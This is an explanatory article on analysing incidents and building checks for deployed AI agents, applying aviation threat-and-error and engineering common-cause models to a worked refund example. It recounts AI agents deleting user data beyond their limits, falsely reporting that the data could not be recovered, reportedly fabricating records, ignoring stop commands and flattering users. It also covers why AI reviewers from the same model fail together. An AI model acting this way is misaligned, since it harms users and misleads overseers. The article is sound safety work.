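# Post-incident analysis and error interception in deployed AI systems

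## Errors, incidents and checks in a deployed AI system

Post-incident analysis is the study of how a harmful event happened and where someone or something could have stopped it. Error interception is the practice of building checks in advance to stop such events. Both are old practices in aviation, medicine and heavy industry, but new in artificial intelligence. Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation, where a research group at the University of Texas developed a model of threats and errors by observing airline crews on ordinary flights.

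A deployed AI system is one that acts on real people, money or machines. Examples include a public chatbot and an agent that an AI company runs only for its own staff, if the agent has working access to networks and tools.

One invented example illustrates all the terms. An online shop uses an AI agent, a language model that can take actions as well as write text, to answer its customers. One customer bought a kettle for £30 and, a few days later, a laptop for £600. The kettle has arrived with a cracked lid, and the laptop is still in the post. The customer asks for a refund on "my last order", which "came broken". The agent looks up the account, takes "last" to mean the most recent order, and refunds the laptop.

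### The parts of the system

A model computes its output from its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and context. The context is the text the instance works from, which here is the customer's message, the order history and whatever the agent has written so far. On a busy afternoon the shop may have four hundred instances answering four hundred customers. They all have the same weights, but none has another's conversation in its context.

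The system prompt is the standing instructions that come before every conversation. To shorten chats, a manager at this shop added a line last spring that forbids follow-up questions about refunds. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the inputs, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. The agent has two tools, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds. The system also includes shared services that many instances read from or write to, such as the order database, the payment queue and a file where one instance can leave notes for the next.

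Three parties are involved: the developer, who built and trained the model; the deployer (the shop), which put it into use and gave it the refund tool; and the user, who is the customer.

Instances within the shop share nearly everything except their context. A second shop that rents the same model has the same weights but its own system prompt, scaffold and tools, so it shares any flaw in the weights but not the first shop's ban on follow-up questions. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) group training, system prompts and scaffolding as "system factors", the features that stay the same from one use to the next, and note that a fault in one of them can produce a whole class of incidents.

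### From threat to undesired state

A threat is a condition outside the model's own action that makes an error more likely or more harmful. The first part of this definition comes from *On error management* (Helmreich, 2000), which defined threats as factors that raise the likelihood of errors. A threat need not involve an attacker. In the refund case, the customer's ambiguous "last" and the manager's ban on questions were both threats. The refund tool's lack of an upper limit was also a threat because it made the error twenty times more expensive, though it didn't cause it. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a support agent gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests blocks its access to the order history.

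*Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) defines an error as any action or inaction by a crew that leads to a deviation from what the crew or its organisation intended or expected. This definition still works if we replace the crew with an AI system or a person running it. Refunding the laptop is therefore an error even if the payment later bounces and nobody loses money, because the definition depends on intention, not outcome. It is also an error even though the agent obeyed every line of its system prompt, because the shop wanted to pay only for broken goods.

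Ezell and colleagues offer four categories for classifying the error. The agent may have overlooked the delivery record (observation), read the record but misunderstood "last" (understanding), seen both possibilities and picked one without asking (decision-making), or settled on the kettle but entered the wrong order number (action execution). They use these categories to describe visible behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind behind it. The right repair depends on the type of error. A clearer order screen might help if the agent overlooked the record, but it would do nothing about the ban on questions.

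Suppose the shop's payment service holds all refunds until midnight, so £600 sits in the queue from the afternoon until then. This is an undesired state, in which an uncaught error has reduced the margin of safety but harm is still avoidable. Helmreich and colleagues had in mind an aircraft low on fuel or on an unstable approach to landing. SKYbrary's *Threat and Error Management (TEM) in Flight Operations*, a reference page on aviation safety, treats managing undesired states as equal in importance to managing threats and errors. The same seems right for software, where a queue or a delay is often the last easy chance to correct the error.

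The refund took a second, but the ban on questions and the lack of a limit on the tool had existed for months. Reason (2000) divided the causes of accidents into active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect on its defences is direct and usually short-lived. Latent conditions result from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers, and go unnoticed until something triggers them. Reason added that these decisions need not have been mistaken. The manager who wanted shorter chats may well have got them, and most customers have only one order open. A latent condition can be a threat, like the ban, or a gap in the checks, like the missing limit. Some threats are not latent, such as an ambiguous message, which arrives with the customer.

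### Incident or near miss

When the money goes out at midnight, the shop has an incident. The two best-known definitions of an incident differ on how much harm an event must cause to count as one.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published the narrower one. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which at least one AI system causes actual harm, directly or at one remove, through the way people develop or use it or because it malfunctions. They list four kinds of harm:

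- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The £600 loss counts as harm to property, which includes financial loss. If the harm could plausibly have followed but did not, the event is an "AI hazard", a category in which Perset and Aranda include near misses.

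The AI Incident Database, a public archive of such events, has a broader scope. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The guide says "alleged" because the editors collect public reports and do not rule on every fact in them. "Implicated" means roughly that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the system. An event counts as "near harm" only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

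On a plain reading, the two definitions sort four versions of the refund story like this:

| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| The £600 goes out and the shop never recovers it | Incident | Incident |
| A bank employee questions the payment and stops it | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| A rule in the scaffold blocks the refund | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not an incident |
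| An engineer spots the missing limit before any wrong refund | Hazard | Issue |

A shop clerk who reads through the queue every evening is harder to classify. Atherton and McGregor count human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, so the clerk would be a built-in safeguard and an error the clerk caught would not be an incident. If the clerk only happened to glance at the queue, the event might count as an incident. This boundary also has a practical drawback, because an archive that mostly leaves out errors stopped by built-in checks cannot be used to measure how often those checks work.

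*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds the same division across the field: most policy definitions require that harm has happened, while several others also include harm that could have happened. Laws that require companies to report use even narrower categories. For tracing causes, it is clearer to use "incident" for events that lead to harm and "near miss" for events that could have. The events leading up to each are often identical until the final step.

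### What a response can do

The chain from the customer's message to the loss of £600 has several interception points, which are places where a person or a piece of software could notice the error and act. The agent could check its own work before calling the refund tool. Later, the scaffold, the clerk, the customer or the bank could catch the error.

Helmreich and colleagues sorted a crew's responses to an error into three types: the crew traps the error, exacerbates it (makes it worse) or fails to respond. For an undesired state, they replaced "trap" with "mitigate". They had no term for stopping an error from spreading beyond the aircraft, presumably because the errors they studied could not spread that way. We need such a term for software that runs in many copies, so we use "contain".

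Trapping an error means detecting and correcting it before it has any consequence. For example, the scaffold might compare every refund request with the delivery record. If the customer reported that an item arrived broken and the agent requests a refund for the laptop, which has not arrived, the scaffold rejects the request. The agent then checks the record again and refunds the kettle instead.

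Containing an error means keeping its consequences within one run, machine or group of users. Suppose there is no such rule, the laptop refund enters the queue, and the agent then tries to record its reading of "last order" in the shared notes file as guidance for other instances. A clerk must approve anything added to that file, so the misreading stays within one conversation. The £600 is still at risk, because containment limits how far an error spreads but doesn't help anyone it has already affected.

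To mitigate is to reduce the harm once an undesired state or an incident has begun. The clerk who finds the refund at eleven in the evening and cancels it is mitigating, and so is the shop that writes to the customer the next morning and gets most of the money back. The clerk's action leaves the shop much better off, but it still falls short of trapping, because for some hours the shop was relying on one person's attention.

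Responding to an error can also make things worse. Suppose the customer immediately points out the mistake. The agent refunds the kettle as well and charges the customer's card £600 to balance the account. The charge goes through immediately, but the laptop refund takes five days, and in the meantime the customer's rent payment fails. Although the agent acted promptly, the outcome is worse than if nobody had done anything until morning.

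### What copying changes

A pilot who sets the wrong altitude endangers one aircraft, and the next aircraft has a different pilot, who will probably set the right one. Instances of the shop's agent, however, all have the same weights and the same ban on questions, so the same misreading may recur wherever a customer with two open orders writes "my last order". It need not recur every time, because models usually generate text with some randomness and the rest of the context varies. But if the agent misreads three in ten such messages and receives two hundred a day, the shop makes sixty wrong refunds a day.

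Pilots across a fleet do share some things, such as a badly written checklist, which Reason would call a latent condition. With copied software, the slip itself also starts to look like a latent condition. Each time an instance reads "last" as "placed last", it makes an active error, but the tendency to do so has been in the weights since training ended.

Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count the harm when one model's failure recurs or is spread over many deployments. Atherton and McGregor call a separate event a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Perset and Aranda allow a series of events to be a single incident, and note that small incidents can add up to a serious one. Sixty wrong refunds might therefore count as sixty incidents, one incident with fifty-nine variants, or a single incident.

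An error can reach many instances by three routes, and an investigator needs to know which one it took because each leaves different traces and needs a different repair.

**Shared weights or settings.** Instances can make the same error without interacting because they share the same weights or settings. Ezell and colleagues cite an example of each. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users. The company could say only that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The sign of a shared fault is the same error appearing in separate conversations, often starting when a change goes live. One repair to the shared part, such as deleting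 the manager's line or going back to an earlier version, can reach every instance at once.

**Spread between instances.** An error spreads when one instance passes it to another through a message, a file or some other shared service. If the shop had left its notes file open, the agent's remark about "last order" would have reached instances that might otherwise have read the message correctly. Investigators can trace such an error by following what each instance read and wrote in turn, and deleting the note matters more than changing the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an error that would stay isolated in a single agent can set off an unnoticed chain of errors among several, often with wider consequences at each step. Agents built on the same model are also likely to share blind spots, which makes them less able to correct a faulty input and lets errors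 spread more easily.

**Inheritance through training.** An error can pass from a model to its successor through the training data. A customer who has just received £600 for a cracked kettle may well give the conversation five stars. If the developer trains its next model on such ratings, the training rewards fast and generous refunds. Ezell and colleagues describe how users may give good marks to answers that are agreeable rather than correct, so that the feedback reinforces the wrong behaviour. A typical sign of inheritance is that the same error appears at a shop that never used the earlier model and has its own system prompt and an empty notes file. Withdrawing the earlier model doesn't fix the new one. The developer has to find the conversations that led to the error and retrain without them, or correct the behaviour with further training.

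## Theory: how threats and errors lead to accidents

In the refund story, each event leads to the next, from an unclear message to a lost £600. Safety researchers disagree about whether real accidents happen this way. The disagreement matters because investigators tend to find the kind of cause that their theory of accidents leads them to look for. The simplest theory is the threat and error management model, which is also the source of the terms "trap", "mitigate" and "undesired state".

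### Where the model came from

In 1994 Delta Air Lines had a new course in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to use all the people, information and equipment available to them. Its managers did not know whether pilots applied the course on ordinary flights. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), describes how the airline asked psychologists at the University of Texas for help, and how they put observers in the cockpit's spare seat on more than 450 scheduled flights within three months.

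At first the observers scored only teamwork, such as leadership and cross-checking. The researchers then had them also record errors, who noticed each one, and what resulted. Later they added threats because, as *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) explains, errors could not be fully understood without their circumstances. Continental Airlines hosted the first full audit of this kind in 1996.

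The model that came out of this work has six steps. The following example extends one of Merritt and Klinect's.

1. A threat arises. Air traffic control changes the landing runway late in the descent.
2. The crew makes an error. One pilot hurriedly enters the approach to runway 26R into the flight computer, when the aircraft should land on the parallel runway, 26L.
3. The crew responds, or fails to. The other pilot should compare the entry with the instruction from the ground. If she catches the slip now, she has trapped it. In this case she misses it.
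4. The aircraft enters an undesired state. It is now flying, quite accurately, towards the wrong runway.
5. The crew responds a second time. The pilots can switch off the autopilot and steer to 26L by hand, or they can start reprogramming the computer.
6. An outcome follows, which may be a recovery, an incident or accident, or a further error.

A further error can start the sequence again. Helmreich and colleagues allowed for a crew making a new mistake while responding to either the first error or the undesired state. In an example from SKYbrary, the crew notices the wrong entry in time, but both pilots then reprogram the approach and nobody attends to the flight path. The aircraft overshoots the runway's centreline, descends late and ends up in an unstable approach. The pilots had stayed "locked in" to the error when the aircraft's position had become the more urgent problem. Merritt and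 Klinect advise recovering first and analysing the causes later.

### What the observers counted

Merritt and Klinect drew on 4,532 flights from 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. Observers logged 19,053 threats, 13,675 errors and 2,589 undesired states, or about four threats and three errors per flight. Crews handled nine in ten threats without making an error. Of the errors, 19% led directly to an undesired state, 6% led to another error, and the rest had no consequences.

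Crews failed to notice or respond to about 45% of their errors. Only 25% of errors had consequences, so at least one in five got no response and still did no harm. A flight that ends well is therefore weak evidence that the checks on it worked. *The NOTECHS+*, a paper on rating pilots' skills, provides some outside support for the 45% figure. It summarises a separate study of 323 flights in which crews missed almost half of 508 errors.

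Only about 30% of undesired states began with a threat that the crew mismanaged, and the rest came from errors that no such threat had triggered. Errors triggered by a mismanaged threat nevertheless seem more likely to lead to an undesired state. If each mismanaged threat led to roughly one error, about 40% of those errors ended in an undesired state, compared with about 15% of other errors. This is a rough estimate from the published totals, and it could be well off if some threats led to several errors each.

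Airlines that face more threats do not necessarily make more errors. In the three audits that Helmreich and colleagues reported in 1999, one airline had 3.3 threats and 0.86 errors per flight, and another had 0.4 threats and 2.5 errors. The airline with the most errors also had the smallest share of errors with consequences, 7%.

An audit in 1996 found that Continental had problems with checklists and no clear guidelines on when to abandon a landing. The airline changed its training and procedures in response, and a second audit in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches outside the limits. However, that figure comes from one of the airline's own managers, and there is no comparison airline.

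### From the cockpit to the operating theatre

Helmreich (2000) applied the model to the death of an eight-year-old boy during ear surgery. The hospital had changed its brand of monitor the day before, so the boy's temperature probe did not fit. The anaesthetist asked for another probe but never connected it. He also did not listen to the boy's chest after inserting the breathing tube, or connect the stethoscope. About half an hour into the operation, carbon dioxide began to build up, and he stopped recording it. Nurses saw him nodding in his chair but said nothing because they feared a confrontation.

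Almost two hours in, the surgeon heard a gurgling sound and realised the tube had come loose. The anaesthetist reconnected it without checking the boy's breathing. Fifteen minutes later the surgeon told him the boy was taking sixty breaths a minute, but the anaesthetist did nothing. When the boy's heart stopped, the emergency team found that the tube was half blocked and that the breathing circuit's heater had melted its plastic.

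Helmreich's analysis of the case identified nine errors in sequence, including the nurses' silence and the surgeon's decision to carry on operating, although the case appears to be one man's gross negligence. Dismissing the anaesthetist would not remove the conditions behind these errors. The hospital had not acted on earlier reports about him and had no policy for monitoring patients, and the profession tolerated exhausted colleagues.

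Hickey, Nosikova and Pham-Hung (2015), in *National Aeronautics and Space Administration "threat and error" model*, later found the same loop in children's heart surgery, where cycles of error preceded about 85% of patient deaths. This does not establish that the cycles caused the deaths, since surgeons may have more chances to err when treating the sickest children, who may also be more likely to die.

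### Four other models

Computer engineers have their own chain of faults, errors and failures, developed by Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie and Brian Randell, three researchers in dependable computing. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a wrong line in a program. An error is a wrong state inside the system, whereas in aviation the word means an act. A failure occurs when the system's service departs from the correct service. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it and produces an error. The error then spreads until it reaches the system's boundary, and the resulting failure becomes a fault for whatever depends on that system. The chain suits ordinary software well but language models less well, because an engineer can't point to a single line that causes a bad tendency in the weights.

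Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice briefly line up. He offered this model as an alternative to blaming individuals, an approach he thought was popular partly because it is legally convenient. He noted that in aviation maintenance, reviewers judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless.

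The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System turns Reason's model into a coding scheme with four levels: the unsafe act, its preconditions (such as fatigue), supervision, and the organisation. *Internal and external risk factors analysis on pilot precondition in Indonesia* describes it as one of the most widely used models of human error. It is especially useful for counting which factors recur across many accident reports, but an analyst can only code what the original investigators wrote down. If they never asked about supervision, the analysis will not show it as a factor, even if it contributed.

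Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is her method for investigating accidents on that basis. Koglbauer (2016), in *A System-Theoretic Model of Threat and Error Management in Flight Instruction*, sets out the requirements. A controller may be a pilot, an autopilot, a manager or a regulator. Each needs a goal, a way to observe the process, a working idea of how the process behaves and a means of acting on it. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

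- the controller takes it, and it causes a hazard;
- the controller fails to take it when safety requires it;
- it comes too early, too late or out of order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Koglbauer compared this with the threat and error model and found the older model too linear to describe feedback or several controllers at once. Suppose a flying instructor takes over from a trainee too late. Under the older model, this is a late response. Koglbauer also looked at why it might happen. The instructor may have been distracted, trusted the trainee's account, expected the automation to cope, or forgotten how long a correction takes. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Koglbauer worked through two such scenarios but did not test whether instructors who learn the method have fewer accidents.

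An investigator who looked into the laptop refund would start in a different place under each model.

| Model | Unit of analysis | What to look for in the laptop refund |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and error management | A crew's response to a threat or error | Who could have noticed the misreading, what they did, and what followed |
| Fault, error, failure | A component and the service it delivers | The ban on questions (fault), the message that activated it, and the path from the misreading to the payment |
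| Layers of defence | A barrier | Why the refund tool had no limit and why no rule compared refunds with deliveries |
| Human Factors Analysis and Classification System | A contributing factor at one of four levels | Codes for the misreading, the unclear message, the supervision of the agent and the pressure to shorten chats |
| STAMP and CAST | A control loop | Whether the manager who banned questions ever saw figures on wrong refunds |

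### The dispute over root causes

Root-cause analysis means tracing an accident back to a cause whose removal would have prevented it. According to *The Moment of Patient Safety*, British healthcare adopted the practice around 2000, along with Reason's Swiss cheese model. Several of the best-known writers on safety think searching for such a cause is a mistake.

Leveson objects that a chain of causes has no natural end. At Tenerife, 583 people died when a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Threat and error management (TEM)* lists a misunderstood clearance, non-standard wording on the radio and poor visibility, which kept the controllers from noticing that the KLM aircraft had started to roll. An investigator could call any of these the root cause, or go further back and ask why one aircraft had to taxi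 along a runway that another was about to use. Leveson argues that in practice people stop where they find someone to blame or something they know how to repair.

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a serious accident requires several small failures together, none of them enough alone, so it has no single root cause. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist, argues that people get through a normal day by adjusting their work to the conditions, and that the same adjustments that usually succeed occasionally combine to cause an accident. If he is right, an investigator who looks only for malfunctions may find none.

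*From threat and error management (TEM) to resilience* (Dekker, 2006) criticizes the threat and error model itself. It draws on Leveson's argument that reliable parts do not necessarily make a safe system. It also argues that what counts as a threat or an error depends on who is judging. One pilot may see a threat in what another considers normal, and the version of events that prevails may owe more to rank than to insight. In one of Dekker's examples, a student pilot kept to his planned circuit while an airliner approached the opposite runway, and ignored the controller's hints to turn in early. The instructor took over and landed. The student then berated the instructor for interfering, because he saw no error to correct.

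Dekker's objection is partly right, as the Texas group's own procedure shows. After every audit, Klinect and colleagues convened a meeting where the airline's representatives and an analyst reviewed the recorded threats and errors and corrected the coding. If an observer had recorded an error because a pilot omitted a spoken call that no written procedure required, they removed it. The count therefore did depend on negotiation, but the negotiators had a written standard to consult, which leaves less room for rank to influence the count than Dekker suggests.

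The critics' most useful warning is about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those readers rated the ending they had heard as more likely than other readers did, and believed they would have expected it anyway. Accident investigators always know the ending. The nodding anaesthetist is an obvious emergency to us, but he may have looked like a familiar nuisance to a nurse who had perhaps seen him nod through other operations that ended well. The usual remedy is to ask, for each decision, what the person could see and had reason to believe at the time.

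Defenders of the older approach have replied forcefully. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) groups resilience engineering and related approaches under the label "New-View" and, as the title makes clear, doubts that they have much substance. Part of the criticism also does not apply to the threat and error model. Helmreich wrote that there is seldom a single cause, and according to SKYbrary, threats, errors and undesired states do not always map neatly onto one another. Observing ordinary flights is close to what Hollnagel recommends, and Klinect and colleagues list Hollnagel and Cook among the researchers whose work marked the period when they developed the model.

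A chain of events can be useful even if it has no root cause. If the second pilot had caught the entry for 26R, the aircraft would not have headed for the wrong runway, whatever the deeper reasons for the slip. That is enough to justify a check at that point. But the chain does not explain why a check was missing or why it failed, and a repair that ignores this may prevent only an exact repeat of the accident. It is probably best to draw the chain first, mark the interception points on it, and then analyse the control around each one.

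### The Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur and investor, was building a prototype with a coding agent made by the software company Replit. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the story from a report in *Fortune*. Lemkin had set limits on what the agent could do and written the important ones in capital letters. For eight days the agent worked well enough, although his trust in it was fading. On the ninth it deleted 1,206 records of company executives from his database. When Lemkin asked whether he could recover the records, the agent said he could not, but he recovered them with the platform's rollback function.

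The threats existed before the ninth day. The agent could delete live records, and Lemkin's limits existed only as text, so nothing outside the model enforced them. Huang adds that Lemkin's request never specified the finished result in a form software could check.

The deletion was the error because it departed from what Lemkin intended, whatever the agent's reasoning had been. Nothing trapped it, because no person or program checked the agent's command before it reached the database.

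The database was then in an undesired state. Lemkin had lost the use of his records, but a copy survived, so he could still avoid permanent loss. The agent's false answer then made matters worse, because a user who believed it might have given up or started rebuilding the database by hand, which would have made a clean recovery harder. In the model's terms, the answer was an additional error, made in response to the first.

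Huang also writes that the agent fabricated four thousand user records to cover the damage. If it produced them after the deletion, they are also part of the loop. Establishing the agent's motive would require the full trajectory, including the order of events and any reasoning text the agent produced. Huang's account retells a press report, so the motive can't be established from it.

The rollback was mitigation. It worked because Lemkin did not treat the agent's answer as final.

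This chain suggests three places for a check: before the deletion, after it, and when the agent reported on the damage. A control-based analysis also examines each controller in turn to explain why those checks were missing.

The agent controlled the database, and it misunderstood the platform in at least one respect, since it gave a false answer about recovery. An investigator would check whether anything in its context described the rollback function, and whether Lemkin's instruction in capital letters was still there on the ninth day. If it was, the agent disregarded it; if not, the scaffold had lost it. These faults need different repairs, but both appear in the chain as "the agent deleted the data".

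Lemkin could control the agent only by writing to it. Much of what he knew about the database also came from the agent, so the system that had made the error was his main source of information about its effects. He was like a flying instructor who has no instruments and must ask the trainee for the altitude. A fairly clear remedy is to give the user a way to check the data and the available backups without going through the model.

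Replit controlled what the agent could access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said within days that the company was introducing an automatic separation between development and live databases. This separation protects live data whether the agent misreads, loses or ignores an instruction, and it also protects users who don't think to give one.

Huang's diagnosis is close to a control-based one. Users authorise a task, software checks single operations, and harm shows up in the outcome, so a person can approve forty-seven steps without approving their combined result. This describes well how approval can fail, but it seems a poor fit for Lemkin's case, since a bulk deletion from a live database is a single operation that a simple rule could have stopped.

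Another of Huang's cases shows the loop breaking at a different point. A researcher at Meta let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email and told it to suggest deletions but take no action until she agreed. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to terminate the process herself. Flying instructors avoid this problem by saying "my controls", a fixed phrase that tells the trainee to stop making any input. But the agent processed the researcher's stop commands like any other text.

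### How far the model transfers to AI

Merritt and Klinect define threats as coming at the crew and errors as coming from it. In a deployed AI system, the closest equivalent of a crew is one AI instance and any person supervising it, because they are the ones who can act during the run. The scaffold then corresponds to the aircraft, with its controls and warning systems. This mapping fits both the refund case and the Replit case.

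The distinction between threats and errors works less well for flaws in the weights, which come from the crew (here, the model) but predate the conversation. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand has a category for this kind of problem, the internal threat, which covers a pilot's fatigue or lack of recent practice. But fatigue passes after a night's sleep, and pilots learn from their mistakes. Dekker treats a failure as a matter of skill only if performance improves with experience. A model instance that misreads a message today is no more likely to read it correctly tomorrow unless someone changes its instructions or the developer retrains the model. The developer and the deployer therefore need the debriefing. Researchers have also built causal frameworks for AI agents that are meant to find the step that made a run fail.

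A second pilot is an effective check because they have both separate instruments and the authority to take over. The nurses in the operating theatre could see the problem but did not feel able to challenge the anaesthetist. The two pilots who reprogrammed their computer together had the authority to act, but for those few minutes neither was watching the aircraft. Merritt and Klinect report that crews who monitor and cross-check well usually make fewer errors and mismanage fewer of them, although this may be because better pilots are also better at monitoring. A person who sees only the agent's summary before clicking "approve" is a weak check because they have little independent information. Another copy of the same model can have its own view of the data and the power to block an action, but it may miss the same errors as the first copy.

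Observing normal flights may be the most valuable part to copy. Helmreich pointed out that incident reports cannot give an error rate, because people file them voluntarily and nobody counts the uneventful days. The equivalent for an AI system is to read a random sample of trajectories, including the many in which nothing went wrong, and record every threat, error and response.

Some of the difficulties that the Texas group faced are easier to handle with AI models. Pilots who expect a penalty behave unusually well in front of an observer, so Klinect and colleagues insisted on anonymity, voluntary participation and a signed agreement with the pilots' association. They knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over anything seen in more than 2,200 observed flights. A model has no job to lose, but it might still behave differently if its context suggested a test. Sampling the records afterwards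 leaves no sign of the review in that context. The staff who write system prompts and approve actions could lose their jobs, so they need the same protection as pilots. Customers need confidentiality because the records contain their messages.

The labor is harder to avoid. Observers trained for five days and often spent three to four hours writing up a single flight. At that rate, a deployer with thousands of runs a day could read only a tiny fraction of them. It also could not safely borrow another company's figures, because error rates differed widely among three airlines.

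The largest obstacle to identifying an agent's errors is the lack of a written standard for what it should do. Airline observers could mark an omitted checklist item as an error because the airline had a checklist. Many deployers, however, have never written down what their agent should do when a customer with two open orders complains about "my last order". Until they do, two careful reviewers can read the same trajectory and disagree about whether it contains an error.

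## Theory: why checks weaken when many copies share an error

A deployer can cheaply add checks to an AI agent by running more copies of a model as reviewers. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss the same errors. A simple calculation using the online shop from the refund story shows how much difference this can make. The figures are invented, so only the comparisons between them matter.

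### Three checks on one refund

Suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong. A rule in the scaffold, an AI reviewer and a clerk then examine every refund, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If their misses are unrelated, the rates multiply:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

Multiplying the failure rates gives one wrong refund in 100,000. This calculation has worked well for hardware because parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software does not automatically get the same gain, because its failures come from design faults.

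Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model splits a component's failures into those it suffers alone and those it shares with the other components, and beta is the shared fraction.

Suppose beta is a tenth. Each check still misses 10% of wrong refunds, but one percentage point of that now has a shared cause, which defeats all three checks at once. The other nine points remain independent:

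0.01 × (0.01 + 0.09³) ≈ 0.000107

About one refund in 9,300 now goes out wrong, roughly 11 times as many as before, although each check on its own is as good as it was. A fourth check barely helps if it has the same weakness.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Wrong refunds past three checks | Wrong refunds past four checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 17,100 | 1 in 19,700 |
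| 10% | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 46% | 1 in 2,170 | 1 in 2,170 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,110 | 1 in 1,110 |

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the model to AI reviewers and shows that adding reviewers cannot reduce misses below the shared part. A reviewer that shares nothing with the others therefore reduces misses far more than another copy would. With beta at 0.1, a fourth check that misses 10% of errors, independently of the others, would cut the shop's wrong refunds to about one in 93,000.

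The right value of beta for AI reviewers is uncertain. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, engineers estimate it with a checklist of 37 questions, which gives 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals and 1% to 10% for sensors and devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the checklist's scores seem arbitrary. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive about 46% from a panel of AI judges built on several companies' models, and assume 90% for a reviewer from the same model family as the agent. The 46% is only indicative, because those judges were scoring text, not auditing an agent. If the 90% is roughly right, three such reviewers do little better than a single reviewer, which would let through 1 wrong refund in 1,000.

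The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every check, when in practice it may defeat two out of three. An AI reviewer may well misread "my last order" just as the agent did, but a rule that compares refunds with deliveries could still catch the error because it doesn't depend on the message.

### Where the shared part comes from

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that root cause. Suppose the order database wrongly lists the laptop as delivered. The wrong entry is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the scaffold's rule, the AI reviewer and the clerk all rely on the same database. Correcting the entry prevents one bad refund, while giving the clerk access to the courier's tracking page also protects the shop against later wrong entries.

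Using a different model for the reviewer would not have helped here. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) likewise points out that agents that vote or debate may all depend on the same search index, measurement stream or tool. If that shared source gives them all wrong evidence, discussion will not correct it.

A reviewer can also adopt the error of the agent it is reviewing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) considers a coding agent that misunderstands what its user wants and then writes both the program and the tests. The program passes because the tests contain the same misunderstanding. Having a second agent write the tests reduces the problem only if that agent does not adopt the first one's interpretation, for example by reading its code or explanation. Even then, two agents on the same model may misread the request in the same way. It is an open question whether a clean context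 is enough or the second agent needs a different model.

For the shop, this suggests showing the reviewer the customer's message and the delivery record, but not the agent's reasons for the refund. The 10% miss rate may also be too low if the shop measured it by planting random mistakes. The reviewer could miss a much larger share of the agent's real mistakes, because a copy of the same model is likely to judge them correct.

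### Hard cases defeat separate designs

Checks can fail together even if they share no parts, because some cases are hard for all of them. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out the consequences for N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the system uses the majority answer.

They gave every input a difficulty, defined as the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on an input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

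chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as the product of their individual failure rates. They fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Take two checks that each miss 10% of wrong refunds:

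- If every wrong refund is equally hard to spot, both checks miss 1%.
- If a fifth of the wrong refunds are hard, so that each check misses half of those and none of the rest, both miss 5%.
- If all the misses fall on the same tenth of the refunds, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing.

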